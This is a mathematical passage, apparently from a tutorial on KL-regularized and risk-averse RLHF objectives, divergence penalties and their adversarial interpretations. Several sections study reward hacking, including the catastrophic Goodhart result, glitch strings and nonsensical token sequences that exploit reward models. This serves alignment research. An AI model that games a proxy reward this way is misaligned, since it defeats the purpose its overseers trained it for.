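For KL, the best policy and its value have closed forms. Let

V = β log E_π0[exp(r/β)] and π*(y) = π0(y) exp((r(y) − V)/β).

The probabilities π* sum to one by the definition of V. Taking logarithms gives r = V + β log(π*/π0), and substituting this for r in the objective gives, for every policy π,

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π0) = V − β KL(π‖π*).

The last term is zero only at π = π*, so π* is the unique best policy and V is its score.

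At β = 1 the products π0 exp(r) are 0.6 × 2.718 = 1.631 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 × 0.018 = 0.002 for C. Dividing them by their sum, 1.933, gives the best policy, π* ≈ (0.844, 0.155, 0.001). Its value is log 1.933 ≈ 0.66, which is its mean reward of 0.84 minus a KL penalty of 0.18. The policy with probabilities 0.72, 0.24 and 0.04 scored 0.52 at the same β, which is 0.14 less, and that difference is its KL divergence from π*.

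The value 0.66 is also the entropic certainty equivalent of π0 at θ = −1. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) describes the whole range that β covers (the paper's β is 1/β here). In the example, V approaches the best reward, 1, as β falls to zero. As β grows, V falls towards the mean of 0.2, passing 0.66 at β = 1 and 0.30 at β = 10. When β is negative, V is below the mean. It is −1.79 at β = −1 and approaches the worst reward, −4, as β rises to zero.

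The risk-seeking valuation barely changes when a very bad output in π0 gets even worse. If C's reward falls from −4 to −40, the reference model's mean drops from 0.2 to −3.4, but V drops only from 0.659 to 0.658. V changes so little because its slope in an output's reward is the policy's probability of producing that output, and the policy produces C about once in a thousand outputs.

### Other divergences

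Any f-divergence works the same way. The argument that produced the optimized certainty equivalent gives, with the sign reversed,

V(r) = min over t of { t + β E_π0[f*((r − t)/β)] },

and the best density ratio π/π0 is the slope of f* at (r − t)/β. Changing the divergence changes f*, and with it the risk measure that the training objective applies to π0.

If the density ratio is capped at w ≤ 1/τ, V is the mean of the best τ fraction of outcomes, whereas CVaR averages the worst outcomes. The best policy is π0 restricted to that best fraction. At τ = 0.8 the fraction consists of all of A and two-thirds of B, which gives the policy (0.75, 0.25, 0) and a value of 0.75.

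For chi-squared, take half the usual divergence, f(w) = ½(w − 1)², which agrees with KL for small changes. If no reward is more than β below the mean, then

V(r) = E_π0[r] + Var(r)/(2β), with w = 1 + (r − E_π0[r])/β.

This is the mean-variance objective with a bonus for variance instead of the usual penalty. At β = 5 the density ratios are 1.16, 0.96 and 0.16, and the value is 0.2 + 0.216 ≈ 0.42. At β = 1 the formula gives 1.28, which is more than the best reward, because it assigns C a negative probability. With the constraint w ≥ 0, the policy assigns C zero probability and the value is 0.71. A KL penalty never reduces an output's probability to zero, since π0 exp(r/β) is positive wherever π0 is.

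| Penalty on the policy | Best density ratio π/π0 | Probabilities of A, B, C | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite for any change | 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.20 |
| KL, β = 1 | exp((r − V)/β) | 0.844, 0.155, 0.001 | 0.66 |
| Half chi-squared, β = 1 | max(0, 1 + (r − t)/β) | 0.867, 0.133, 0 | 0.71 |
| Cap, τ = 0.8 | 1/τ for the best outcomes, 0 for the worst, the remainder between | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.75 |
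| None | all weight on the highest reward | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |

### Rare outputs with very high rewards

The divergences give similar results in the table, but very different ones when a very rare output has a very high reward. Add a glitch string to the example, with reference probability one in a million and a learned reward of 30. Under KL at β = 1, its weight before normalization is 10⁻⁶ × e³⁰ ≈ 10.7 million, against 1.9 for the other three outputs together, so the best policy produces the glitch almost every time. Its expected reward is about 30 and its KL penalty is 13.8, which raises V to 16.2. Under the half chi-squared penalty at the same β, the glitch's density ratio is only about 30, so the policy produces it about three times in 100,000.

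Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the extreme form of this problem in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call a reward distribution *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a reward above x falls more slowly than e^(−sx) for every s > 0. The mean of exp(r/β) under π0 is then infinite for every β, and so is V. They prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has a mean reward above M and a KL divergence from π0 below ε.

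The proof raises the probability of the event r > x to c/x. That adds at least about c to the mean reward, and for small c/x it costs roughly

(c/x) × log((c/x)/P(r > x)).

When the reward has a heavy tail, −log P(r > x) grows more slowly than any multiple of x, so making rewards above x more likely can raise the mean by a fixed amount with a KL that approaches zero as x grows. Suppose P(r > x) = exp(−√x). Raising the probability of rewards above one million to 1 in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the mean for a KL of about 0.01. Raising the probability of rewards above 100 million to 1 in 10 million also adds at least 10, for a KL of about 0.001.

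With a lighter tail, the closed form for V supplies a bound. For every policy and every β,

E_π[r] ≤ β log E_π0[exp(r/β)] + β KL(π‖π0),

so a bounded KL means a bounded reward as soon as the exponential mean is finite for one β. If the reward is normally distributed under π0 with standard deviation σ, the best choice of β bounds the gain by σ√(2 KL), which shrinks to zero with the KL. Exponential tails lie on the border. If P(r > x) = e^(−x), V is infinite for β ≤ 1 and finite for β > 1, but a small KL budget still buys only a small gain.

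Kwa and colleagues write the learned reward, or *proxy*, as true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the utility is not, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward while their KL goes to zero. The bound for light tails applies to the utility, so in the limit these policies have no more utility than the reference model. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the utility, and the utility has no upper limit, the utility of the best policy grows without bound as β goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of utility. They also note that many other policies reach a high proxy reward, so training may not end up at one of the low-KL policies.

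A finite set of outputs has a bounded reward, so no real language model meets the definition exactly. In practice, it matters whether rewards follow a heavy-tailed curve up to very large values. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. On most samples the scores looked normal or otherwise light-tailed, and one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, scored highly. The best sequence scored about 1.9 points above the ordinary score of the base model, Llama 2-chat, but its log-probability under the base model was −1,340. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 from the base model and gain about 0.02 in reward. There was therefore little evidence of heavy tails in these reward models, although light-tailed scores do not prove light-tailed errors, and two reward models are a small sample.

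### What a Rényi penalty guarantees

The Rényi divergence of order a > 1 is D_a(π‖π0) = log E_π0[w^a]/(a − 1). It never decreases as a grows, and it tends to KL as a tends to 1. At order 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. As a goes to infinity, it tends to the logarithm of the largest density ratio. The policy that gained 10 points with a KL of 0.01 has an order-2 divergence of about 977.

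Huiming Zhang, Binghan Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, maximize the mean reward subject to D_a ≤ ε. They assume that the reward has a finite moment of order a/(a − 1) under π0, which at order 2 means a finite variance. The best policy is then proportional to

π0(y) × max(0, r(y) − t)^(1/(a − 1)),

with t chosen to use up the budget. It drops outputs with rewards below t and raises the rest by a power of the reward instead of an exponential. If the budget is at least −log of the probability that π0 gives to its highest-reward outputs, the policy produces only those. In the three-output example that probability is 0.6, so a budget of 0.51 already allows a policy that always gives A, whatever the order.

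Their guarantee needs a stronger assumption, *sub-Weibull* tails, where the probability that the reward lies more than x from its mean is at most 2 exp(−(x/K)^s) for some scale K and exponent s > 0. Exponents below 1 allow heavy tails such as exp(−√x) but exclude power laws. For every policy, the gain in mean reward over π0 is at most a constant times

2^(1/s) (D_a + c)^(1/s) + 2,

where c depends only on a and s. A fixed budget therefore caps the proxy reward, which a KL budget doesn't do. The bound stays above a positive constant even at D_a = 0, so it doesn't show that a small budget buys a small gain.

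At order 2, a shorter argument fills that gap. The gain is the mean of (w − 1)(r − E_π0[r]) under π0, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds it by σ√(exp(D_2) − 1), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under π0. The bound needs only a finite variance, so it covers many power laws, and it goes to zero as the budget does. For large budgets it grows exponentially, while the sub-Weibull bound grows only as a power of the budget.

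The same theory covers best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from π0 and keeps the one with the highest reward. Each output has n chances of being drawn, so best-of-n raises its probability at most n-fold. The Rényi divergence of best-of-n from π0 is therefore at most log n at every order. With sub-Weibull rewards, the mean reward of best-of-n grows at most like (log n)^(1/s).

Both results limit the proxy reward but do not determine the true utility. Kwa and colleagues studied the policy that a cap on the density ratio selects, which keeps only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. The proxy reward is finite at any fixed τ. But if the error is independent of the utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the mean utility falls back to the reference model's as τ shrinks and the threshold rises.

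Huiming Zhang and colleagues tested this gap between proxy and true reward experimentally. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a small reward model and scored the results with a stronger reward model that was not used in training. Because ordinary reward models appear light-tailed, they made the tails heavy by raising the size of each reward to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. Under KL, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from π0. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it generally rose and levelled off. The pattern was similar when the policy could feed the target reward model nonsensical token sequences to exploit it. All orders used β = 1, and a Rényi penalty of these orders is never smaller than the KL penalty at the same β, so part of the stability may come from a stronger penalty. The stronger reward model is also only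 a stand-in for human judgment.

### The adversary that lowers rewards

The KL penalty has a second reading, which follows from the acceptable reward functions of the previous section. There, KL(q‖π0)/θ was the largest expected loss under q among all reward functions X with E_π0[exp(−θX)] ≤ 1. Put the policy π in place of q, 1/β in place of θ and −Δ in place of X:

β KL(π‖π0) = max of E_π[Δ] over all Δ with E_π0[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1.

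Subtracting both sides from the mean reward gives

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π0) = min of E_π[r − Δ] over the same Δ.

The penalized score of a policy is therefore its ordinary mean reward after an adversary has changed the rewards in the most damaging permitted way. The adversary subtracts Δ(y) from the reward of each output y but does not change the probabilities. Its best choice is Δ = β log(π/π0), which lowers the reward of every output that the policy has made more likely and raises the reward of every output it has made less likely.

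Ortega and Lee derived this game by penalizing the adversary's changes exponentially instead of constraining them. Their formula for Δ differs by a constant, which shifts every reward equally and so leaves the best policy unchanged. In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022), Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues converted that penalty into the constraint above and called the set of rewards r − Δ that satisfy it the *robust set*. They also derived this set for a family of divergences that includes KL in both directions. Doubling β doubles every permitted change, so a stronger divergence penalty on the policy gives a larger robust set.

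At the best policy, the adversary leaves every output with the same reward. Since r = V + β log(π*/π0), it subtracts Δ = r − V from each output's reward. In the example, it takes 0.34 from A and adds 0.66 to B and 4.66 to C, leaving all three with a reward of 0.66. The policy is then indifferent between its outputs, like a player who randomizes at a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by switching alone). Ortega and Lee use this to explain why the best policy randomizes, since the adversary could cut the reward of any output that the policy weighted too heavily.

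Indifference does not hold for outputs that the policy drops. Under the half chi-squared penalty at β = 1, the adversary changes the rewards of A and B to 0.71 but raises C's only to −2.84, so choosing C would still lower the policy's expected reward.

*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turned the indifference condition into a training method for mathematical reasoning. The method estimates V for each prompt from eight outputs of the reference model, then trains the policy to minimize the squared difference between β log(π/π0) and r − V, which is zero for every output exactly when π = π*. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it solved 76.2% of a standard set of competition problems, and its KL from the reference model was 0.078. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, solved 74.4% with a KL of 0.133. The experiments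 used β = 1/2 to estimate V and β = 0.001 in training. When the two values differ, no policy satisfies the condition exactly, so the results support the method more than the identity behind it.

*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves the reward-game result for any convex penalty and for tasks with many steps. It also shows that the regularized policy is optimal for the worst-case reward when the penalty is removed. This second result is not very informative in the one-step KL case, because the worst-case reward is the same for every output, which makes every policy optimal. Only π* has the highest guaranteed mean reward when each policy is evaluated over its own robust set.

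### What the robust set covers

If the true reward lies in the robust set, every policy π has a true mean reward at least as high as its penalized score. By Jensen's inequality, E_π0[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1 implies E_π0[Δ] ≤ 0, so the set contains only errors for which the reference model's true mean reward is at least as high as the reward model's estimate of it. If the reward model overrates A and is right about B and C, the true reward lies outside the set, however small the error.

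A weaker guarantee covers every error. Shifting Δ by a constant until it meets the constraint gives

E_π[r − Δ] ≥ E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π0) − β log E_π0[exp(Δ/β)].

Suppose the reward model overrates A by 1, so that A's true reward is 0. The last term is then log(0.6e + 0.4) ≈ 0.71, which lowers the guarantee for π* at β = 1 from 0.66 to −0.05. The policy's true mean reward is −0.004, so the bound is close here.

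The guarantee also depends on the exact value of the objective. Many reinforcement learning methods add an entropy bonus, which equals a constant minus the KL divergence from the uniform distribution. Using the entropy instead of the divergence leaves the best policy unchanged, but it adds β log n to the objective, for n possible outputs, which raises the score above what the policy can earn. The constraint on the adversary becomes a sum of exponentials instead of an average, and even Δ = 0 violates it when there is more than one output. Earlier work found that entropy-regularized policies are not robust to their own training reward, and that more regularization can make them less robust. Brekelmans and colleagues attribute these findings to the difference between the two objectives, and both conclusions reverse when the divergence replaces the entropy.

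Another limit for language models is that the adversary acts on each prompt separately, but a reward model's errors can be correlated across prompts. For example, a reward model that prefers long answers will prefer them on almost every prompt. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) treats such errors as outside the existing equivalences between robustness and regularization. Those equivalences assume *rectangular* sets, where the adversary chooses its change for each situation independently. According to *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), penalizing which situations an agent visits, rather than its choices within each, does give robustness against adversaries whose changes are correlated across situations.

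### Optimistic and cautious at once

The value 0.66 is both a risk-seeking valuation, where the rewards are fixed and the policy varies, and a worst case, where the policy is fixed and the rewards vary. In the risk-seeking reading, the policy reweights the outputs of π0 towards higher rewards. This reading is an identity about the objective and gives no guarantee if the rewards are wrong. In the worst-case reading, the guarantee holds for reward errors inside the robust set.

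Both readings fail when the error of the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under π0, because E_π0[exp(Δ/β)] is infinite for every β. The true reward is then outside every robust set and the weaker bound is minus infinity, just as the optimistic value of the proxy is infinite. In the glitch example, if the string's true reward is 0, the best KL policy scores 16.2 and the weaker bound subtracts 16.2, which leaves a guarantee of about zero.

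The trained policy is not averse to risk in its own outputs under either reading. At β = 10, the best KL policy produces C 6.5% of the time, and it would get the same score from a certain reward of 0.38 at the same KL. Guarding against draws of C requires a risk-averse objective, which adds a second adversary that reweights the policy's own outputs.

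## How does a risk-averse objective act as an adversary that reweights outputs?

A risk-averse objective replaces the policy's mean reward with its certainty equivalent and keeps the divergence penalty:

J(π) = U_π(r) − β KL(π‖π0),

where U_π(r) is the certainty equivalent of the reward when π produces the outputs. The worst-case formula, with π as the distribution that the adversary starts from, turns the maximum of J into

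max over π, min over q of { E_q[r] + α(q‖π) − β KL(π‖π0) }.

The penalty function α is the same as before, but it now measures how far q is from π instead of π0. For entropic risk, it is KL(q‖π)/θ.

The formula describes a game with two moves. The policy π moves first, with a penalty of β KL(π‖π0) for departing from the reference model π0. The adversary then chooses q given π, with a penalty of α(q‖π) for departing from π. The policy's score is the mean reward under q plus the adversary's penalty, minus its own penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* (Coache and Jaimungal, 2022) uses the same order for tasks with many steps, with an adversary that chooses density ratios from a set that depends on the policy. The formula here applies the risk measure only to the raw reward, and applying it to the regularized return changes the trained policy.

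The best risk-neutral policy at β = 1, about (0.844, 0.155, 0.001), does poorly in this game. At θ = 1 the adversary multiplies each probability by exp(−r) and rescales, which cancels the factor exp(r) that training introduced. So q equals the reference model, as it does whenever θ = 1/β, and C has probability 0.1, about 105 times its probability under the policy. The mean reward under q is 0.2 and the adversary's penalty adds 0.46, so the certainty equivalent is 0.66. Subtracting the policy's own KL penalty of 0.18 leaves a score of 0.48.

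### Exchanging the two maximizations

For optimized certainty equivalents, U_π(r) is itself a maximum, over t, of t + E_π[u(r − t)]. The whole problem is then a maximum over π and t together, and we can take the two in either order. For a fixed t, the policy faces an ordinary risk-neutral problem with the reward u(r − t) in place of r. The closed form for the KL penalty gives its solution and its value:

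π_t(y) ∝ π0(y) exp(u(r(y) − t)/β) and G(t) = t + β log E_π0[exp(u(r − t)/β)].

The last step is to find the t* that maximizes G, which is a search over one number for each prompt. Where u is differentiable, the slope of G is 1 − E_{π_t}[u′(r − t)], which is zero when the adversary's density ratios, u′(r − t), average to one under π_t. *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2024) applies the same exchange to tasks with many steps. It chooses the threshold that maximizes the sum of the threshold and the estimated risk-neutral value that results from it.

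The solution is a risk-neutral policy for a concave transform of the reward. *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2023) also requires that u(0) = 0 and that 1 is a slope of u at zero. If u is smooth at zero, the transform leaves small differences in reward near t* nearly unchanged, while it magnifies differences well below t* and shrinks differences well above it.

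For CVaR, u(z) = min(z, 0)/τ, so π* is proportional to π0 exp(min(r, t*)/(τβ)). This is the risk-neutral policy for a reward clipped at t*, with penalty strength τβ.

### The double-exponential policy

For entropic risk, the best t for a given policy is its certainty equivalent. Substituting this and u(z) = (1 − e^(−θz))/θ into π_t gives

π*(y) ∝ π0(y) exp(−exp(−θr(y))/(θβM)), with M = E_π*[exp(−θr)].

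The formula is implicit because M depends on the policy. At θ = β = 1, the values of exp(−r) are 0.368 for A, 1 for B and 54.6 for C. Trying M = 0.434 gives products of 0.6 × exp(−0.848) = 0.257 for A, 0.3 × exp(−2.304) = 0.030 for B, and practically zero for C. Dividing by their sum gives π* ≈ (0.896, 0.104, 0). Under this policy, the average of exp(−r) is 0.896 × 0.368 + 0.104 = 0.434, which matches the trial value of M.

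The adversary reweights π* to q ≈ (0.76, 0.24, 0), which lowers the mean reward from 0.896 to 0.76. Adding the adversary's penalty of 0.075 gives a certainty equivalent of 0.835. Subtracting the KL penalty of 0.25 gives a score of 0.59, compared with 0.48 for the best risk-neutral policy.

The adversary gains almost nothing by upweighting C, because the policy gives C a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁵. The risk-averse policy lowers C's probability by a factor that is doubly exponential in the reward, while a risk-neutral policy at the same β lowers it by a factor that is only exponential.

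The table compares the best policies for four risk measures at β = 1.

| Risk measure | Reward that the policy effectively maximizes | Probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | r | 0.844, 0.155, 0.001 |
| Chi-squared, κ = 1 | (r − t*) − (r − t*)²/4, with t* = 0.87 | 0.867, 0.133, 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Entropic risk, θ = 1 | −exp(−r)/0.434 | 0.896, 0.104, 10⁻⁵⁵ |
| CVaR, τ = 0.2 | 5 × min(r, 1) | 0.997, 0.003, 2 × 10⁻¹² |

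Risk aversion also makes these policies less varied. Once the policy stops producing C, the harmless but useless answer B is the worst remaining output, and the adversary puts its weight on it. The CVaR policy ends up almost as concentrated as one that always gives A.

### Averaging rewards and mixing policies

An optimized certainty equivalent is concave in the reward but convex in the policy. It is the maximum over t of t + E_π[u(r − t)], which is linear in the policy's probabilities for each t, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, make this argument for CVaR with the signs reversed, since they measure risk rather than value.

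Mixing two policies means tossing a coin to decide which one answers, which adds risk. At θ = 1, a policy that always gives A has a certainty equivalent of 1 and one that always gives B has 0. A fair coin toss between them has a certainty equivalent of 0.38, less than the average of 0.5. Averaging the two rewards output by output instead gives a certain 0.5. Acciaio and Svindland (2013), in *Are law-invariant risk functions concave on distributions?*, prove that the mean is, under mild conditions, the only certainty equivalent of this kind that is concave in the distribution. They also construct a coherent risk measure that is neither convex nor concave in it. Under those conditions, the objective is therefore concave in the policy only if it gives up risk aversion.

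The KL penalty pulls the other way, because −β KL(π‖π0) is concave in π. For entropic risk we can work out which effect wins. If the probabilities change in a direction d, with entries that sum to zero, the second derivative of J is

(1/θ) (Σ d(y) q(y)/π(y))² − β Σ d(y)²/π(y).

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most zero in every direction exactly when the chi-squared divergence of q from π is at most θβ. In the example with θ = β = 1, the divergence is 0.20 at π*, so J is concave there, but it is 7.3 at the reference model, where training starts, so J is not concave there.

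The CVaR objective can have a local optimum that is worse than the global one. At τ = 0.2 and β = 1, G(t) has two peaks. The higher is at t = 1, with a score of 0.49 and the policy in the table. The other is at t = 0, with a score of −0.11 and the policy (0.667, 0.333, 0). This second policy is a local optimum because its worst fifth consists entirely of B, and moving a little probability from B to A doesn't change that, so CVaR stays at 0 while the KL penalty grows. CVaR starts to rise only when B's probability falls below 0.2.

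Training from the reference model can stop at the worse policy. Initially the best t is 0, so the clipped rewards of A and B are both 0 and only C is penalized. A method that multiplies each probability by an exponential of its clipped reward removes C but keeps A twice as likely as B, so it converges to (0.667, 0.333, 0). Scanning t finds the better policy immediately, but it requires averages over π0 that include the rare bad outputs.

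Risk-seeking objectives avoid this difficulty. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) note in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* that the risk-seeking entropic objective, (1/θ) log E_π[exp(θr)], is concave in the policy, because the logarithm is concave and the expectation inside it is linear in the policy. With a KL penalty, the objective has a single best policy. In the game, the adversary becomes a partner who chooses q to maximize E_q[r] − KL(q‖π)/θ.

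### Who has to commit first

The policy must move first. Suppose the adversary had to fix q before the policy chose π. For entropic risk the policy's score would be

E_q[r] + KL(q‖π)/θ − β KL(π‖π0).

The policy could then raise its score without limit by making some output that q gives weight to almost impossible. KL(q‖π) would grow without bound as that output's probability approached zero, while the policy's own penalty could never exceed β log 10, about 2.3β, because the least likely output under π0 has probability 0.1. If the adversary commits to (0.76, 0.24, 0) at θ = β = 1, a policy that gives B a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and otherwise gives A scores 5.2, although no output has a reward above 1. Nearly all of that score is the KL penalty on the adversary for weighting an output that the policy has since dropped. For CVaR, the score becomes infinite once the output's probability is low enough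 to push the density ratio above its cap.

The same thing happens for every q, so min over q of max over π is infinite, while max over π of min over q is 0.59. Because the two values differ, the game has no saddle point, or Nash equilibrium. The minimax theorem would guarantee that the order of min and max doesn't matter, but it requires a payoff that is concave in π, and KL(q‖π) is convex in π. In the risk-neutral reading of the KL penalty, the adversary that lowers rewards does lead to an equilibrium, because its permitted changes depend on π0, which is fixed.

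The policy π* is a poor response to its own adversary. With q frozen at (0.76, 0.24, 0), π* scores 0.59, while (0.95, 0.05, 0) and (0.80, 0.20, 0) both score 0.62, so π* is a local minimum between A and B. A training method that froze q while improving the policy would therefore drive the policy away from π*.

If we fix t instead of q, the reward u(r − t) doesn't depend on the policy, the problem is concave, and its only solution is π_t. Alternating between the best t and the best π never lowers J, although it can still stop at a local optimum such as the CVaR policy above.

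### The policy gradient

Training changes the model's parameters φ by small steps that increase J. The *policy gradient* expresses the direction of the step as an average over sampled outputs:

∇J = E_π[ (u(r − t*) − β log(π/π0)) ∇ log π ].

The optimal t* changes with the policy, but this has no first-order effect on the objective because t* already maximizes it (the *envelope theorem*). The formula is the ordinary RLHF gradient with u(r − t*) as the reward.

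Write ℓ = q/π for the adversary's density ratio. Since u(r − t*) is the adversary's minimum for that output,

u(r − t*) = ℓ (r − t*) + f(ℓ).

Coache and Jaimungal derive both parts for general convex risk measures and discuss why the second matters. The penalty is an average under π, so its gradient isn't zero even when the adversary's choice is held fixed. For entropic risk, omitting f(ℓ) would leave −ℓ log ℓ/θ as the reward. This rises with r until r is 1/θ above the certainty equivalent and then falls, so beyond that point better outputs would score lower.

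With both parts included, the entropic reward is (1 − ℓ)/θ, so it penalizes each sample in proportion to the adversary's density ratio ℓ. At the reference model with θ = 1, the rewards are 0.94 for A, 0.83 for B and −8.13 for C. The gap between A and B is only 0.11, compared with 1 in the raw reward, so early training almost entirely works to remove C. At π* the rewards of A and B are 0.15 and −1.30, a gap of 1.46, because by then the adversary weights B most.

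### The condition for an optimum

A similar gradient exists for any smooth objective R(π), even if it isn't an average of rewards. Let R′_π(y) be the rate at which R changes as output y gains probability, up to a constant that is the same for all outputs. If a policy with positive probability on every output maximizes R(π) − β KL(π‖π0), then R′_π(y) − β log(π(y)/π0(y)) has the same value for every y. Equivalently,

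π*(y) ∝ π0(y) exp(R′_π*(y)/β).

For the mean reward, R′ is r and the formula is explicit. For entropic risk, the formula gives the double-exponential policy. At θ = β = 1, the common value for A and B is −0.25. In general the condition is implicit, and without concavity several policies can satisfy it, including local optima and minima.

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, solve this condition for an optimistic objective, the expected highest reward among k outputs. The effective reward is k times the integral of F^(k−1) up to r(y), where F(x) is the probability that the optimal policy's reward is at most x. If outputs either succeed or fail, the objective is the probability that at least one of k succeeds. The optimal policy is then the risk-neutral one with β replaced by β/(k(1 − p*)^(k−1)), where p* is the optimal policy's success rate.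 The effective penalty is therefore stronger on prompts the model already solves.

Reversing the objective gives a risk-averse version, the mean of the lowest reward among k outputs. It is a weighted average of CVaRs. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, it equals p^k, the chance that all k outputs succeed, where p is the success rate. Raising p slightly increases it at a rate of k p^(k−1), which is tiny on hard prompts. When the reference model succeeds 10% of the time, k = 4 and β = 0.2, the optimistic objective raises the success rate to about 52% and the risk-neutral one raises it to 94%. Gradient training on the risk-averse objective stops at 10.2%, with a score of almost zero, although a policy that nearly always succeeds would score 0.54. On a prompt where the model usually fails, the adversary can still put weight on failures after any small change to the policy, so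 small improvements barely raise the objective.

### Small batches

The density ratio depends on the whole policy through M or t*, which no one can compute exactly for a language model. Takakura and colleagues estimate R′ from a batch of outputs. Their method draws several outputs per prompt (eight by default), computes the effective reward of each as if the batch were the whole distribution, and passes these rewards to GRPO, a standard algorithm that compares outputs for the same prompt.

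For entropic risk, the batch estimate of M is the average of exp(−θr) over the samples. Eight draws from the reference model contain no C 43% of the time, and the estimated certainty equivalent is then about 0.5 instead of −1.79. The problem is worse when C is rarer. Under the best risk-neutral policy, C appears in fewer than one batch in a hundred. When it does appear, its estimated density ratio is about 7.5, which is 14 times smaller than the true ratio of 105, because no estimated ratio can exceed N in a batch of N samples.

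On average, these errors make the policy look safer than it is when batches are small. Optimized certainty equivalents are convex in the policy, so by Jensen's inequality the average estimate over many batches is never below the true value. For CVaR at τ = 0.1, the worst tenth of a batch of eight is less than one sample, so the estimate is the lowest reward in the batch. For the reference model, this estimate averages −2.3, while the true CVaR is −4.

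Takakura and colleagues bound the mean squared error of the estimated reward for a family of best-of-N objectives. The bound is proportional to 1/m for a batch of m outputs, regardless of the number of possible outputs. For best-of-four with eight samples, however, it is 18 times the square of the maximum reward, which is larger than the error can ever be. The bound also assumes that the adversary's or partner's density ratio varies smoothly with an output's rank, so it doesn't apply to CVaR, where the ratio jumps from 1/τ to 0. In their experiments, the method worked with eight samples even for best-of-16, but the objectives were optimistic. Their convergence proof requires concavity, though the method runs without it.

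Larger batches reduce sampling noise but not errors in the reward model. Shapiro and Li prove that a tiny probability of a sufficiently extreme outcome can move CVaR by any amount. Value at risk barely moves if that probability is below its level. But when rewards are bounded and τ is moderate, such an outcome has little effect on CVaR. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives −20 to a harmless output that π* produces once in a million draws. The CVaR of π* at τ = 0.2 falls by about 0.0001. Its entropic certainty equivalent at θ = 1 falls from 0.835 to −6.2, because exp(20) is nearly 500 million. Only about one in 125,000 batches of eight would contain that output, and the change could not be detected from the others.

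## When can risk aversion be replaced by a different divergence?

When the risk measure is applied to the regularized return, r − β log(π/π0), risk aversion doesn't change the best policy. For entropic risk, the objective is the risk-neutral one with the KL divergence replaced by a Rényi divergence. When the risk measure is applied to the raw reward, each prompt has a divergence penalty that reproduces the risk-averse policy, but with few exceptions that penalty differs from prompt to prompt.

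### Risk aversion on the regularized return

Write R_π(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y)/π0(y)) for the regularized return of output y. The best risk-neutral policy π* satisfies r = V + β log(π*/π0), with V = β log E_π0[exp(r/β)]. Substituting this for r gives, for every policy π,

R_π(y) = V − β log(π(y)/π*(y)).

When π = π*, the logarithm is zero and every output earns V. This is the indifference condition from the reward game, which Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call generation consistency in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*.

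A sure amount contains no risk, so risk aversion has no effect on it. Suppose that the certainty equivalent U never exceeds the mean and equals the payment itself when the payment is certain, as every optimized certainty equivalent does. Then

U_π(R_π) ≤ E_π[R_π] = V − β KL(π‖π*) ≤ V,

and π* reaches the upper limit V. It is therefore still the unique best policy, whatever the risk measure. This elementary proof assumes that the policy can reach π*, that the risk measure treats each prompt separately, and that an output's reward is fixed, which rules out noisy rewards.

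In the example at β = 1, π* has a regularized return of 0.66 on every output, so its CVaR and worst case are also 0.66. The policy (0.72, 0.24, 0.04) has a mean regularized return of 0.52, but its CVaR at τ = 0.2 is −0.44 and its entropic certainty equivalent at θ = 1 is −0.32. Risk aversion lowers the score of every other policy but leaves the score of π* unchanged.

The CVaR objective of Liu and colleagues, which evaluates the regularized return separately for each prompt, has this form. If the policy were unrestricted, it would have the same optimum at every τ, so any effect of τ on their trained models must come from the limits of the model or the training.

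Tang and colleagues go further and drop the mean reward from the objective. Their loss is half the variance of the regularized return, which is zero only at π*. The variance can be computed over outputs sampled from any model that covers the same outputs as π0. In a small test with outputs from π0, the variance loss converged to π*, but the ordinary KL-regularized policy gradient did not.

### Entropic risk and the Rényi divergence

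Cash invariance lets us take V out of the certainty equivalent. The shortfall V − U_π(R_π) is then the risk of −β log(π/π*), so each risk measure defines its own distance from π to π*. For the mean, this distance is β KL(π‖π*). For entropic risk,

E_π[exp(−θR_π)] = exp(−θV) E_π[(π/π*)^(θβ)],

and taking the logarithm and dividing by −θ gives

U_π(R_π) = V − β D_a(π‖π*), with a = 1 + θβ.

With θ = β = 1, the order is 2. The order-2 divergence of (0.72, 0.24, 0.04) from π* is 0.98, and 0.66 − 0.98 = −0.32, as before. For CVaR, the distance is β times the average of log(π/π*) over the τ fraction of outputs where this log ratio is largest. For the worst output, the distance is β times the Rényi divergence of infinite order, which is the largest value of log(π/π*).

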